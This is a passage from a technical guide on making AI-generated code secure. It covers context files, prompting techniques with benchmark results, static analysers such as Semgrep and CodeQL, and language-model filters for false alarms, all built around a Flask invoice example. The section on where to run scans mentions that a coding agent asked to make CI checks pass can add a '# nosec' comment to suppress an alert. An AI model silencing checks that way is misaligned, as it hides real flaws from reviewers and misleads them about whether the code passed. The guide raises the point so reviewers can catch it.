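Telling the agents to follow the project's existing structure and style widened the gap in both experiments. The researchers put this instruction in the prompt, but similar lines are common in context files. In the C and C++ tasks, warning the agents about copying bugs or reminding them about security in general narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Sun and colleagues therefore advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work. If the shop already has a download function that joins user input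 to a path, an agent told to match existing code could repeat the fault in the invoice function.

### Context for the invoice function

The shop's developers could add these lines to their context file:

```markdown
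## Invoices
- Customers may read only their own invoices.
- The `invoices` table links each `filename` to a `customer_id`.
  Compare it with `current_user.id`; if they differ, return 404.
- Send files with `send_from_directory`. Never join user input to a path.
- Test each invoice route by requesting another customer's invoice.
```

The rule about who may read an invoice and the note about the `invoices` table both address the missing ownership check (CWE-639). The rule alone might not be enough, because the model would still have to find or guess where the shop records an invoice's owner. The line about `send_from_directory` addresses the path traversal (CWE-22). The function may have been in the model's training data, but the line discourages copying an older, unsafe download function. The line about testing fixes neither fault, but the test it requires would fail if the ownership check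 were missing.

A model that follows these lines might write:

```python
@app.route("/invoice")
@login_required
def invoice():
    name = request.args["name"]
    record = Invoice.query.filter_by(filename=name).first_or_404()
    if record.customer_id != current_user.id:
        abort(404)
    return send_from_directory("/srv/invoices", record.filename)
```

The database lookup also helps against path traversal, since no invoice is named `../../etc/passwd`. Returning 404 ("not found") for another user's invoice avoids confirming that it exists.

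These lines take up space in every session when they are in the project's top-level context file. The developers could move them to a file in the invoice folder, but a Codex session started in the top folder would not load them. OpenCode would load them when it opened the invoice code. Wherever the lines are kept, a developer who renames `customer_id` has to update them in the same pull request.

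## Asking for quality and security in the prompt

A context file applies to every session in a project. For a single task, a developer can put similar instructions in the prompt and ask the model to work in a particular way, such as planning first or criticising its own draft.

### Six techniques for the invoice function

Suppose the developer starts with "Write a Flask route that lets a logged-in customer download an invoice." Each technique adds something to this request.

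| Technique | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| General reminder | "Make sure the code is secure." |
| Named weakness | "Prevent path traversal (CWE-22) and authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639)." |
| Exact requirements | "Look up the invoice's `customer_id` and return 404 unless it equals `current_user.id`. Send the file with `send_from_directory`." |
| Worked example | "Here is our route for downloading receipts, which checks the owner. Write the invoice route in the same way." |
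| Plan before the code | "First list the steps, including who may call the function and what could go wrong. Then write the code." |
| Self-critique and revision | After the first draft: "Review this code and find security problems with it." Then: "Use your review to improve the code." |

A general reminder to write secure code takes seconds to add, but it doesn't specify what "secure" means for the function being written. Naming a weakness to avoid is more specific, and exact requirements leave little open to interpretation. Developers can also include worked examples for the model to imitate, which researchers call few-shot prompting.

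Planning and self-critique change the steps the model follows to produce code. A plan that mentions ownership becomes part of the text the model works from, which makes an ownership check more likely in the code that follows. In self-critique, the model is given its own draft and lists the faults, then is given both the draft and the list and writes a new version. This takes three calls to the model (a call is one request and its answer), while the other techniques can be done in one. Self-critique is also limited to the information the model has been given. The model can tell from the draft that the file name goes into the path unchecked, but not which table records an invoice's owner.

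### Why exact requirements are hard to write

To write the exact requirements in the table, the developer has to realise that a customer can change the number in the address. A developer who realises this has already found the fault and could add the check by hand in a few lines. The developer also has to know that `send_from_directory` exists and where the shop records ownership.

The 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (2025) require a model to write 28 server programs in each of 14 programming environments. A program succeeds only if it works and withstands the benchmark's attacks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) quotes published results in which the success rate was 56% when the prompt didn't mention security, 66% with a general reminder to follow best practices, and 69% with exact instructions against every weakness the task is prone to. The exact instructions added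 only three points to what the general reminder achieved, and *BaxBench* calls that prompt "unrealistic" because a developer would have to foresee all those weaknesses.

Naming a weakness in the prompt takes less knowledge, but it has to be the right weakness. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the model first analyses the risks of the task, and the tool then adds matching CWE entries to the prompt. With the small model Qwen3-8B, 94% of the C++ programs were safe, compared with 14% when the researchers added randomly chosen entries. For Java, the figures were 96% and 67%. A developer who can't name the weakness may therefore be able to let the model do it.

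Worked examples take the most preparation, because someone has to have secure code of the right kind. A faulty example can also do harm, because agents tend to copy insecure code they find nearby.

### Experiments on older models

The best-known comparison of these techniques is *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, by Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024). They found 15 techniques in the literature and dropped those that need worked examples, reasoning that most developers don't have secure ones ready. They turned the rest into seven prompt templates and gave 150 task descriptions to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all since replaced. Each task can easily lead to code with a known weakness, but the description doesn't mention it. (Morkonda and colleagues later took their 81 requests from the same collection.) Tony and colleagues then counted the weaknesses that Bandit, a static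 analyser for Python, reported in each program.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| The word "secure" added | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Measures against the expected weakness | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| "Prevent the top CWE weaknesses" | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| "Act as a software security expert" | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
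| Self-critique and revision | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

*Weaknesses per program that Bandit reported, from Tony and colleagues*

Self-critique did best on GPT-4, where it cut the number of weaknesses by about two-thirds. Telling the model to act as an expert made little difference on any of the three models. On GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the differences in weaknesses per line of code could all be due to chance. The prompts with measures against the expected weakness took the most work. The researchers had to summarise MITRE's advice for each weakness, and they called writing these prompts tedious.

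The self-critique result looked very promising, but the comparison was uneven because self-critique used at least three calls to the model, compared with one for the plain prompt. The researchers also confirmed that the programs did their job by reading them, which is a weaker check than running tests.

Developers seldom use these prompting techniques in practice. For *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025), Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba studied ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub and Hacker News. Of about 12,000 prompts, 83% were plain requests, with no examples, step-by-step reasoning or role for the model. The researchers ran SonarQube on about 7,600 code files from these conversations and found no significant difference between prompt patterns in maintainability, reliability or security issues.

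This is weak evidence that wording makes no difference. The developers chose their own prompts, so those who wrote elaborate ones may have had harder tasks. The typical file was also a snippet in which SonarQube found no issues, which left little to improve.

### Security reminders on newer models

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a security reminder on current agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Their 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent writes a function, a file or a large part of a project from a description that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and replay an attack on it. The researchers ran four agents on all the tasks twice, adding a sentence the second time that asked for code that is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

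| Model | No reminder | One-sentence reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

*Share of tasks with a working and secure program, from Wu, Ge and colleagues*

A one-sentence reminder improved the results of three of the four models by 15 to 21 points, and the share of working programs hardly changed. These are large gains for one sentence, but they were uneven, and even the best model failed more than half of the tasks. With the reminder, the three models succeeded on about half of the tasks that involved file paths, but almost never on those where the program had to withhold information that a user shouldn't see. Wu, Ge and colleagues argue that agents write a local safeguard when it is part of writing the code well, but miss rules that the description never states. The invoice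 function has one fault of each kind, so a reminder would probably help more with the path traversal than with the missing ownership check.

A longer reminder has side effects. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 specifications for small and medium-sized web applications. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included hashed passwords, secure cookies, protection against SQL injection, and a rule that "users can act only on their own resources". Several scanners then checked all 400 applications.

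The paragraph cut the number of findings by about a third with both tools, from an average of 20 per application to between 13 and 14. Serious findings in the code the agents wrote fell from 103 to 54. Most of the improvement was in settings, such as missing security headers and careless cookie options. Scanners like these can't determine which user owns which record, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents followed the ownership rule.

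The number of outside packages declared per application doubled, from about three to more than six. Known serious vulnerabilities in these packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents had treated the requirements as features to build. Among the JavaScript applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. Three packages accounted for all the serious vulnerabilities that came only from newly added packages. Twelve applications met the same requirements with alternatives that had none, so Andročec recommends naming the libraries in the prompt as well as the protections. The evidence is limited because there were only twelve such applications and the agents chose the libraries themselves, but the advice takes little effort to follow. Andročec also advises leaving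 out requirements the application doesn't need.

Other tests found smaller effects. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an instruction to apply security best practices lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% across five older models, though Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. That test had only 50 prompts, so each model's change amounts to a few programs. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) reports that different security wordings changed which weaknesses appeared in Python code but did not reduce them. *SecureForge* (2026) compared automatically optimised prompts with two baselines, a "secure" prompt and one that described the weakness under test. The optimised prompts reduced weaknesses more than either baseline did.

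The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and on how much freedom it has. An agent that builds a whole application chooses the defaults, and it sees the reminder before choosing them. It can also respond by doing more work. In Andročec's experiment, the security paragraph raised Claude Code's median time per application from 180 to 350 seconds. Part of the apparent effect of the wording may therefore come from the extra work.

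### Comparing techniques at an equal number of calls

Making more attempts can improve results without any special technique. Suppose a model writes a correct and secure function in one attempt out of four. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. A technique that makes four calls and succeeds half the time would succeed twice as often as a single attempt, but it could still be worse than making four ordinary attempts and choosing the best result.

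Picking well is the difficult part. The usual method is best-of-n, in which the model writes n programs and a ranking rule keeps one. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, used it as the yardstick for a large comparison of techniques. Kadam's version works in three steps:

1. Send the same request n times, with enough randomness that the programs differ.
2. Discard the programs that fail the example tests given in the prompt.
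3. Run static analysers on the rest and keep the program with the fewest findings, counting serious ones more heavily.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of techniques for improving generated code. About three-quarters of the reported results were improvements in the quality that the technique targeted. But only 70 studies measured any quality other than the targeted one and correctness, and few gave the technique and its baseline the same number of model calls. Kadam also warns about two of the techniques above. In one benchmark, almost no model could produce correct code that met five style requirements at once. In another study, GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them, and after five rounds the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 38%.

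For the re-evaluation, Kadam ran ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The techniques included:

- an instruction that names the desired quality
- a plan before the code
- self-critique and revision
- a second instance of the model acting as reviewer
- retrieval of style guides and secure examples
- a repair loop driven by static analysers' alerts
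- best-of-n itself

The other three were forms of additional training, which only the Gemma models received. Each technique had a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task. Techniques that need only one call, such as the quality instruction, used the remaining calls for more attempts, which were ranked by the same rule as in best-of-n.

With a single call, there are no candidates to rank, so the results show the effect of the wording alone. Without the quality instruction, the models' code had between 21 and 29 maintainability issues per thousand lines, and adding it raised the count by 4 to 7 on all four models. Planning also raised the count on all four. The programs got longer, but each one also contained more issues, so the increase isn't an artefact of counting per line. The code's complexity and its readability, as rated by a model, barely changed. The counts may have risen because a model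 asked for quality adds structure and comments, which give the analyser more to flag.

The comparison with best-of-n at four calls needs care because best-of-n's ranking rule selects for low analyser counts. Kadam therefore gives most weight to four measures that the rule does not use: complexity, the judge's score, and the functional and secure rate on each of the CWEval and BaxBench benchmarks. With four models, that makes 16 comparisons for each technique.

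| Technique | Better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Plan before the code | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-critique and revision | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second model instance as reviewer | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieved guides and examples | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Repair loop driven by alerts | 1 | 10 | 5 |

*Number of the 16 comparisons in Kadam's re-evaluation; "better" and "worse" mean beyond the 95% interval*

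Whether self-critique appears to help depends on the baseline. It left 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than a single attempt, which a paper could fairly report as a success, but 4.2 to 5.4 more than best-of-n when both used four calls. The ranking rule favours best-of-n on this count, but the measures outside the rule also favoured best-of-n.

The repair loop and the additional training both beat best-of-n on analyser counts, with the repair loop's code having 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines. The improvement did not extend to the other measures. The judge rated the repair loop's code below best-of-n's on all four models, and the trained models showed no clear difference in 21 of their 24 comparisons.

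With best-of-n, drawing more programs from either Gemma model lowered the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+, an old set of short exercises, presumably because the selection rule sometimes picked a tidy program that was wrong. Most other techniques also lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that were already near the maximum. On contest problems published after all four models had finished training, no technique made a detectable difference to correctness.

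The pattern held when Kadam added nine more models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. With four calls, best-of-n left fewer maintainability issues on all nine models than any of the five techniques that do not use analyser feedback. On seven of the nine, it also produced code that was both functional and secure on CWEval more often than any of the five. The choice of model also made a large difference. Across all 13 models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not faster code.

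### Sixty-six techniques on one model

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. A fixed rule selected up to ten from each family of techniques, half of them the most cited and half recent ones with the largest reported gains. Of the 66, 51 beat a single attempt on every measure of the quality they targeted. Against best-of-n, on the main measure of that quality, one was clearly better, 22 clearly worse and 43 not clearly different. The better one was CodeChain, a form of self-revision that builds on the structure of earlier drafts, but with 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such results.

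This comparison is less even than the one with ten techniques. The main best-of-n run used 4.2 calls per task, while the typical prompting technique used 1.9 and most of the specially trained models used one. Some of the 22 losses may be due to this difference, so Kadam repeated best-of-n with two to eight calls and compared each family with the run closest to its typical number of calls. In this comparison, 19 of the 66 techniques did better than best-of-n on all their target measures, up from 16. These counts don't account for the margin of error, but they suggest that the difference in calls doesn't explain much of the overall result.

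The choice of measure mattered more for security. Of 29 security techniques, 23 led a detector of insecure patterns to raise fewer alerts than best-of-n did, but only six had a higher rate of code that was both functional and secure. A technique can therefore reduce alerts without producing more programs that work and resist attack.

Kadam, the sole author, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the titles and abstracts, read most of the full texts and extract the data, and reviewed its decisions. A colleague of Kadam's, who did not see the model's decisions, repeated samples of the work and agreed with 91% of the screening decisions but only 79% of the judgements about whether a technique had helped or harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the four models in the main comparison and the main judge of readability, though a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave broadly similar ratings.

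The re-evaluation is stronger evidence than the review because its main results come from running programs and analysers. Of the 52 reimplemented techniques that Kadam could check against a published number, 48 came within 5% of it. However, one person reimplemented the techniques, and nobody else has repeated the work.

### What only the prompt can supply

Most of these techniques improve on a single attempt, which is what a developer gets by default. In the comparison of 66, eight of the ten prompting techniques did so, and five of the ten also beat best-of-n at two calls. Adding a sentence to the prompt requires no test harness, analyser or ranking rule. A team without these can only choose between a better prompt and a plain one, and in Wu, Ge and colleagues' experiment the one-sentence security reminder was well worth including for three of the four models.

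Kadam's results also provide little evidence on whether stating exact requirements helps. The quality instruction named a quality in general terms. In the maintainability benchmarks, the task included the benchmark's own requirement for every technique and for the single attempt, so the comparison shows only what a technique adds once the developer has said what the code must do.

That value is considerable for the invoice function, because best-of-n can only choose among the programs the model has written. If the model isn't given the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, all four drafts may omit the ownership check, and the analysers in the ranking rule cannot detect the omission. The drafts are then far from independent, because they share the same gap in their instructions.

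The developer can also combine the two methods by stating the ownership rule in the prompt, including a test in which one customer requests another's invoice, and asking for four drafts. The ranking rule would then discard any draft that returns the invoice.

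## Scanning generated code with static analysers

A static analyser is usually the easiest check to run on generated code. It needs no test data or running program, so a team can scan every change automatically, even before anyone has read it. The scan produces a list of alerts, each with a rule and a line of code.

### From source code to an alert

An analyser first parses the program's text into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree is a piece of the program, and the nodes below it are its parts. In `send_file("/srv/invoices/" + name)`, the top node is a function call. The nodes below it are the function's name and its argument, an addition that joins a fixed string and a variable. The tree leaves out spacing and line breaks, so the layout of the code doesn't affect the result.

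The simplest rules compare the tree with a pattern. Bandit runs a set of small checks on the tree of a Python program, such as whether the program calls `eval`, which executes text as code. Semgrep, which supports many languages, uses patterns that look like the code they match. A pattern for the path traversal in the invoice function could be:

```
send_file($FOLDER + $NAME)
```

Here `$FOLDER` and `$NAME` stand for any expression. The pattern matches the insecure invoice function, but it also matches a safe version that checks the name two lines earlier. It misses an unsafe version that stores the path in a variable before calling `send_file(path)`.

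Taint analysis avoids many of these mistakes by following data through the program. CodeQL stores the program in a database, including how values pass from one variable or function to another. Its rules are queries on that database. A typical security query lists sources (places where untrusted data enters), sinks (operations that are dangerous with untrusted data) and sanitisers (steps that make the data safe). It raises an alert if data can get from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitiser. Some Semgrep rules also trace data, though less precisely.

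Somebody has to write these lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers for every web framework and library. A missing sanitiser causes false alarms on safe code, and a missing source or sink causes the analyser to overlook real flaws. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fixed lists caused both problems even in a mature taint analyser.

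### Scanning the invoice function

In the original invoice function, a taint analyser can trace the file name in four steps:

1. `request.args["name"]` is a source, because the person sending the request controls it.
2. The assignment copies the value into `name`.
3. `"/srv/invoices/" + name` produces a longer text that still contains the value.
4. `send_file` is a sink, because it opens whatever file the path leads to.

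The analyser reports path traversal (CWE-22) because the input doesn't pass through a sanitiser. The alert disappears if the developer switches to `send_from_directory` and the analyser's lists record that this function only serves files from the specified folder.

Bandit would probably not report code that lets a user choose a file path. *SecDrift* (2026), which used Bandit and Semgrep to compare generated Python code for different business sectors, counts alerts from Bandit's rule B108 as path traversal. But B108 looks for fixed temporary folders such as `/tmp`, not paths chosen by a user. A tool can therefore list a CWE number among its rules and still miss most forms of that weakness.

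No standard rule will catch the missing ownership check (CWE-639), because the fault is a missing comparison. Deleting the two lines that compare `record.customer_id` with `current_user.id` from the corrected function does not change the scan result. Without those lines, the function has the same structure as one that correctly sends any page of the product catalogue to any customer, and nothing in the code indicates that invoices are private and catalogue pages are not. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorisation checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect.

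The shop could write its own rule to report any function that reads the `Invoice` table without mentioning `customer_id`. The rule would catch the original mistake if it came back, but it would miss a function that compared `customer_id` with the wrong value. A developer would also have to think of the problem before writing the rule.

### How much a clean report is worth

To find out how often analysers are right about generated code, someone has to read the code and label it by hand. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, did this for 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, critiqued and revised. GPT-4o attempted 108 tasks ten times each, and each task tends to provoke one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every program for its task's weakness, and another independently checked one program per task.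 Their labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94). They found that 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

The researchers then compared these labels with the output of CodeQL and Semgrep. Recall, the share of vulnerable programs that a tool flagged, was 0.34 for CodeQL and 0.54 for Semgrep. Precision, the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable, was 0.67 for CodeQL and 0.52 for Semgrep.

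Of the 1,080 programs, about 421 were vulnerable, and Semgrep flagged 227 of those (54%). These made up 52% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 437 programs, 210 of them wrongly. It did not flag the other 643, of which 194 (30%) were vulnerable.

| Programs flagged by | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms | Vulnerable if flagged | Vulnerable if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
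| Semgrep | 227 | 194 | 210 | 52% | 30% |
| CodeQL | 143 | 278 | 71 | 67% | 32% |
| Either tool | 244 | 177 | 241 | 50% | 30% |
| Both tools | 126 | 295 | 40 | 76% | 32% |

*Approximate counts, calculated from the recall and precision that Firouzi and Ghafari report*

A clean report from Semgrep therefore lowers the chance of a flaw only from 39% to about 30%, and one from CodeQL to about 32%. An alert is more informative, particularly when both tools raise it. But a tool that never raised an alert would have been right about 61% of these programs, and by the same calculation Semgrep was right about 63% and CodeQL about 68%. (The paper's abstract gives 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, which doesn't fit its own table of recall and precision.)

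Using both CodeQL and Semgrep helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Both flagged the same 30% of the vulnerable programs, so together they found 58% (0.34 + 0.54 − 0.30). With independent misses, they would have found 70% (1 − 0.66 × 0.46). CodeQL added only about 17 flaws to those Semgrep found, and a program with a clean report from both tools still had a 30% chance of being vulnerable. The overlap was even greater in *SecDrift*, where Bandit raised an alert on all 515 flagged programs and Semgrep on only 363 of them.

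Developers count on one check to make up for another. Ami, Moran and colleagues surveyed practitioners about security analysers for *False negative* (2023) and received 39 valid responses. Almost all respondents expected a flaw in an analyser to have at most a moderate impact on their applications, because they also used other tools or manual review. A second analyser often fails to catch what the first one misses, though manual review may well catch it.

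One program that neither tool flagged was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on `example.com`. It checked the address against a pattern, but `https://example.com@evil.com` could still get through. A browser would treat the `example.com` before the `@` as a user name and go to `evil.com`. Deciding whether the check is good enough requires knowing how browsers read addresses.

Some caution is necessary with these results. The reviewers looked for only one weakness per program, so a "secure" program may contain others, and some of the false alarms may be correct reports of a different weakness. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it had already criticised and revised its own code before the analysers scanned it. That revision may have removed some of the more obvious flaws, which would make recall look worse.

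### Accuracy depends on the weakness

Lunghi and colleagues checked alerts against attacks and security tests instead of reviewers' labels. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs written by three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two versions of Qwen2.5. One of their benchmarks, SecEvalPlus, has 140 tasks with separate tests for functionality and security. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. For DeepSeek, they flagged about nine out of 215.

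The analysers raised alerts more often on the Python tasks from BaxBench, but the alerts were no more useful. Of DeepSeek's working applications, 41% were open to at least one of the benchmark's attacks, compared with 38.6% of the flagged ones, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. The most frequent alert was for a setting that makes the application accept connections from other machines. That can be a mistake on a developer's laptop, but these tasks required it. The alerts were slightly informative for Qwen2.5-72B, with 68% of flagged applications open to attack compared with 61% overall.

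On a third benchmark, RiskyPy, the same analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. The benchmark favours high rates because it includes only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution. The analysers also flagged most of the secure programs, so a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than any other. A language model decided which programs were insecure, which can be hard even for experienced engineers. Two of them labelled the same 50 programs as a check on the model's verdicts and agreed on only 33.

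Other researchers report much better accuracy. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), an expert audited flagged code in generated projects and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's. The audit covered only flagged code, so it didn't measure how much the tools missed. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. In that study, 12 of the 41 CodeQL rules had been written for the scenarios being tested, and CodeQL had flagged half of the inspected programs. Most programs in everyday code raise no alert, so the same error rate among unflagged programs would mean lower recall there.

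*Broken by Default* used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 generated programs, mostly in C, each contained a flaw. CodeQL found none of these flaws. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged two of the programs, and only because those two also called a risky function for joining strings. Many of the flaws were integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the memory reserved for it. CodeQL's queries for integer overflows look for untrusted input or a known unsafe pattern, not for all arithmetic that can overflow.

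Recall in these studies ranges from zero to 94%, and much of the difference comes from the choice of weaknesses and rules, so a single accuracy figure for an analyser is of little use to a team. A team learns more by running the analyser on a few known flaws of the kinds that would hurt the project, such as the two in the invoice function, and seeing which ones it reports.

### Where to run the scan

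A team can run the same analyser at several points between writing the code and merging it.

| Where the scan runs | What it offers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the editor | Alerts appear while the developer is still working on the code | A coding agent may change files that nobody has open |
| Before a commit | Covers commits by people and agents on that machine | One command-line option skips it, and a slow scan tempts people to use it |
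| In CI | Scans every pull request with the same rules and settings | Someone can merge the change without reading the alerts |
| As a merge condition | Nobody can merge until the alerts are dealt with | False alarms hold up good code |

Fast tools suit the early stages. Bandit and Semgrep can usually check a changed file in seconds. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line that a model generated, although this slowed generation considerably. CodeQL must first build a database of the project, so it fits better in CI. Many tools can write their results in a common format called SARIF, which lets the CI server attach alerts to the changed lines of a pull request.

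The argument for requiring a clean scan before merging is that developers ignore advisory alerts, especially when agents produce more code than anyone can read. The drawback is that an imprecise analyser also blocks code that lacks the weakness it reports. If a team had refused to merge any program in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample that Semgrep flagged, it would have blocked 437 programs, 210 of them without the reported weakness, and let 194 vulnerable programs through. A sensible compromise is to show all alerts in CI but block merging only for new alerts from a few rules that are usually correct in that project.

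Developers can get past a blocked merge by suppressing the alert, for example with a `# nosec` comment for Bandit. A coding agent asked to make the CI checks pass can add such a comment too, so reviewers should look for new ones in the diff. Old suppressions also accumulate. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which about half of all suppressions no longer suppressed anything because the code had changed. An obsolete suppression can still hide a real flaw that someone later introduces on the same line.

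Developers also need to understand the alerts they receive. *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* (2025) describes a C function that returns the address of memory it is about to give up. CodeQL's message, "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd", doesn't explain the danger or suggest a repair. Mamede, Campos and colleagues built a tool that uses GPT-4o to turn such alerts into structured reports. In their experiment, 25 developers took 67% as long with these reports as with reports from CodeQL and Amazon Q, and more of their repairs were correct. Each new report included a suggested patch, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the clearer explanation.

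### Filtering false alarms with a language model

False alarms are a particular problem in large projects. When Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, ran CodeQL on 120 Java projects, they classified 96% of the 865 alerts as false. Many false alarms arise because the analyser doesn't understand a safeguard. Suppose the invoice function contained these lines:

```python
if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+\.pdf", name):
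    abort(404)
return send_file("/srv/invoices/" + name)
```

The first line accepts only names such as `1041.pdf`, which prevents path traversal. An analyser that doesn't treat this check as a sanitiser will still report a path traversal vulnerability. A language model can identify the alert as false from the code of the check, so researchers now use models to sort alerts.

*ZeroFalse* (2025), by Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, is a good example of how such a filter works:

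1. CodeQL scans the project and records the path from source to sink for each alert.
2. The filter collects the code along that path, including the definitions of the functions it passes through.
3. It adds 10 to 20 short rules for the weakness in question, covering risky patterns, safe ones and operations that people often mistake for sanitisers.
4. A model decides from this material alone whether the alert is real and states how confident it is.

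The researchers tested ten models on 58 alerts, 35 of them false, from seven open-source Java projects. GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false alarms and kept all 23 real flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept every real flaw but dismissed only eight false alarms. GPT-5 did very well, but the set is small and 29 of the false alarms came from two projects. The researchers labelled the alerts by comparing them with the fix for a known vulnerability, so a real flaw that the fix didn't touch would have counted as a false alarm.

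Xiong and Zhang used coding agents, which can open other files before judging an alert. They first tested these on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them secure. Between them, four analysers flagged 98.3% of the secure programs. After SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed the alerts, that share fell to 6.3%. On the same benchmark, *QASecClaw* (2026) reports a drop from 560 false alarms to 64, with a 3.1% loss of recall.

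Results were worse on real projects. Xiong and Zhang drew 50 CodeQL alerts at random from open-source Java projects and labelled them by hand. They found that 31 were false and 19 were real.

| Model and agent | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
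| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

*Counts calculated from the percentages that Xiong and Zhang report; the totals vary, presumably because some runs gave no verdict*

GPT-5 with OpenHands removed the largest share of false alarms, but it also discarded two-thirds of the real flaws. Discarding a real flaw is worse than keeping a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes, because the flaw may stay in the program for years.

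Another test suggests that agents can do much better. Xiong and Zhang took 50 alerts from C and C++ projects whose flaws were repaired after Claude Sonnet 4's training ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only one of 28 real flaws. Without an agent, and given only the alert and the flagged file, the same model recognised eight of the 22 false alarms. Most of the improvement came from opening other files and working in several steps. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study and may do better, but 50 alerts are too few to establish how often any of these models dismisses a real flaw.

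*Memoir* shows how a high score can hide this problem. The system stores the reasons for past false alarms and reuses them on new alerts. With GPT-4o, its F1 score for recognising false alarms, which combines precision and recall, was 98.8%. But only six alerts in the test were real flaws, and it dismissed three of them. Because nearly all the alerts were false, a filter that dismissed every alert would have scored about 97.7%.

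Guan and colleagues also tried the system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. With CodeQL, false alarms fell from 30 to 6 and precision rose from 0.42 to 0.68. With another analyser, XCheck, false alarms fell from 149 to 8 and precision rose from 0.65 to 0.85. If precision has its usual meaning here, these figures imply that the number of real flaws on the list also fell, from about 22 to 13 for CodeQL and from about 277 to 45 for XCheck. Guan and colleagues warn that their figures don't show whether the filter kept every real flaw. The paper also contains signs of an unfinished draft, including a passage on what to conclude "If the actual results show the same pattern", so its numbers deserve little weight.

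It can be unclear what counts as a false alarm when a warning is about code quality. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues tested three models on four sets of warnings that they had labelled themselves, so the models could not have seen the answers. They supplied the coding standard with each warning. The best model's F1 score ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Models were nearly always right about inconsistent indentation, but in one set the best of them was right about only 26 of 45 warnings for a rule that limits which objects a function may use.

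Having several instances of a model debate a warning mostly didn't help. On the two hardest rules, debate lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 63% to 47%. Taking a vote among five answers made little difference and cost five times as much. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the cost per warning rose from 0.9 cents to about 4.6 cents.

A filter seems most useful for ranking alerts. A team that keeps the dismissed alerts at the bottom of the list and checks a sample of them saves most of the review time and can notice when the filter dismisses real flaws.

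### Using a model as the scanner

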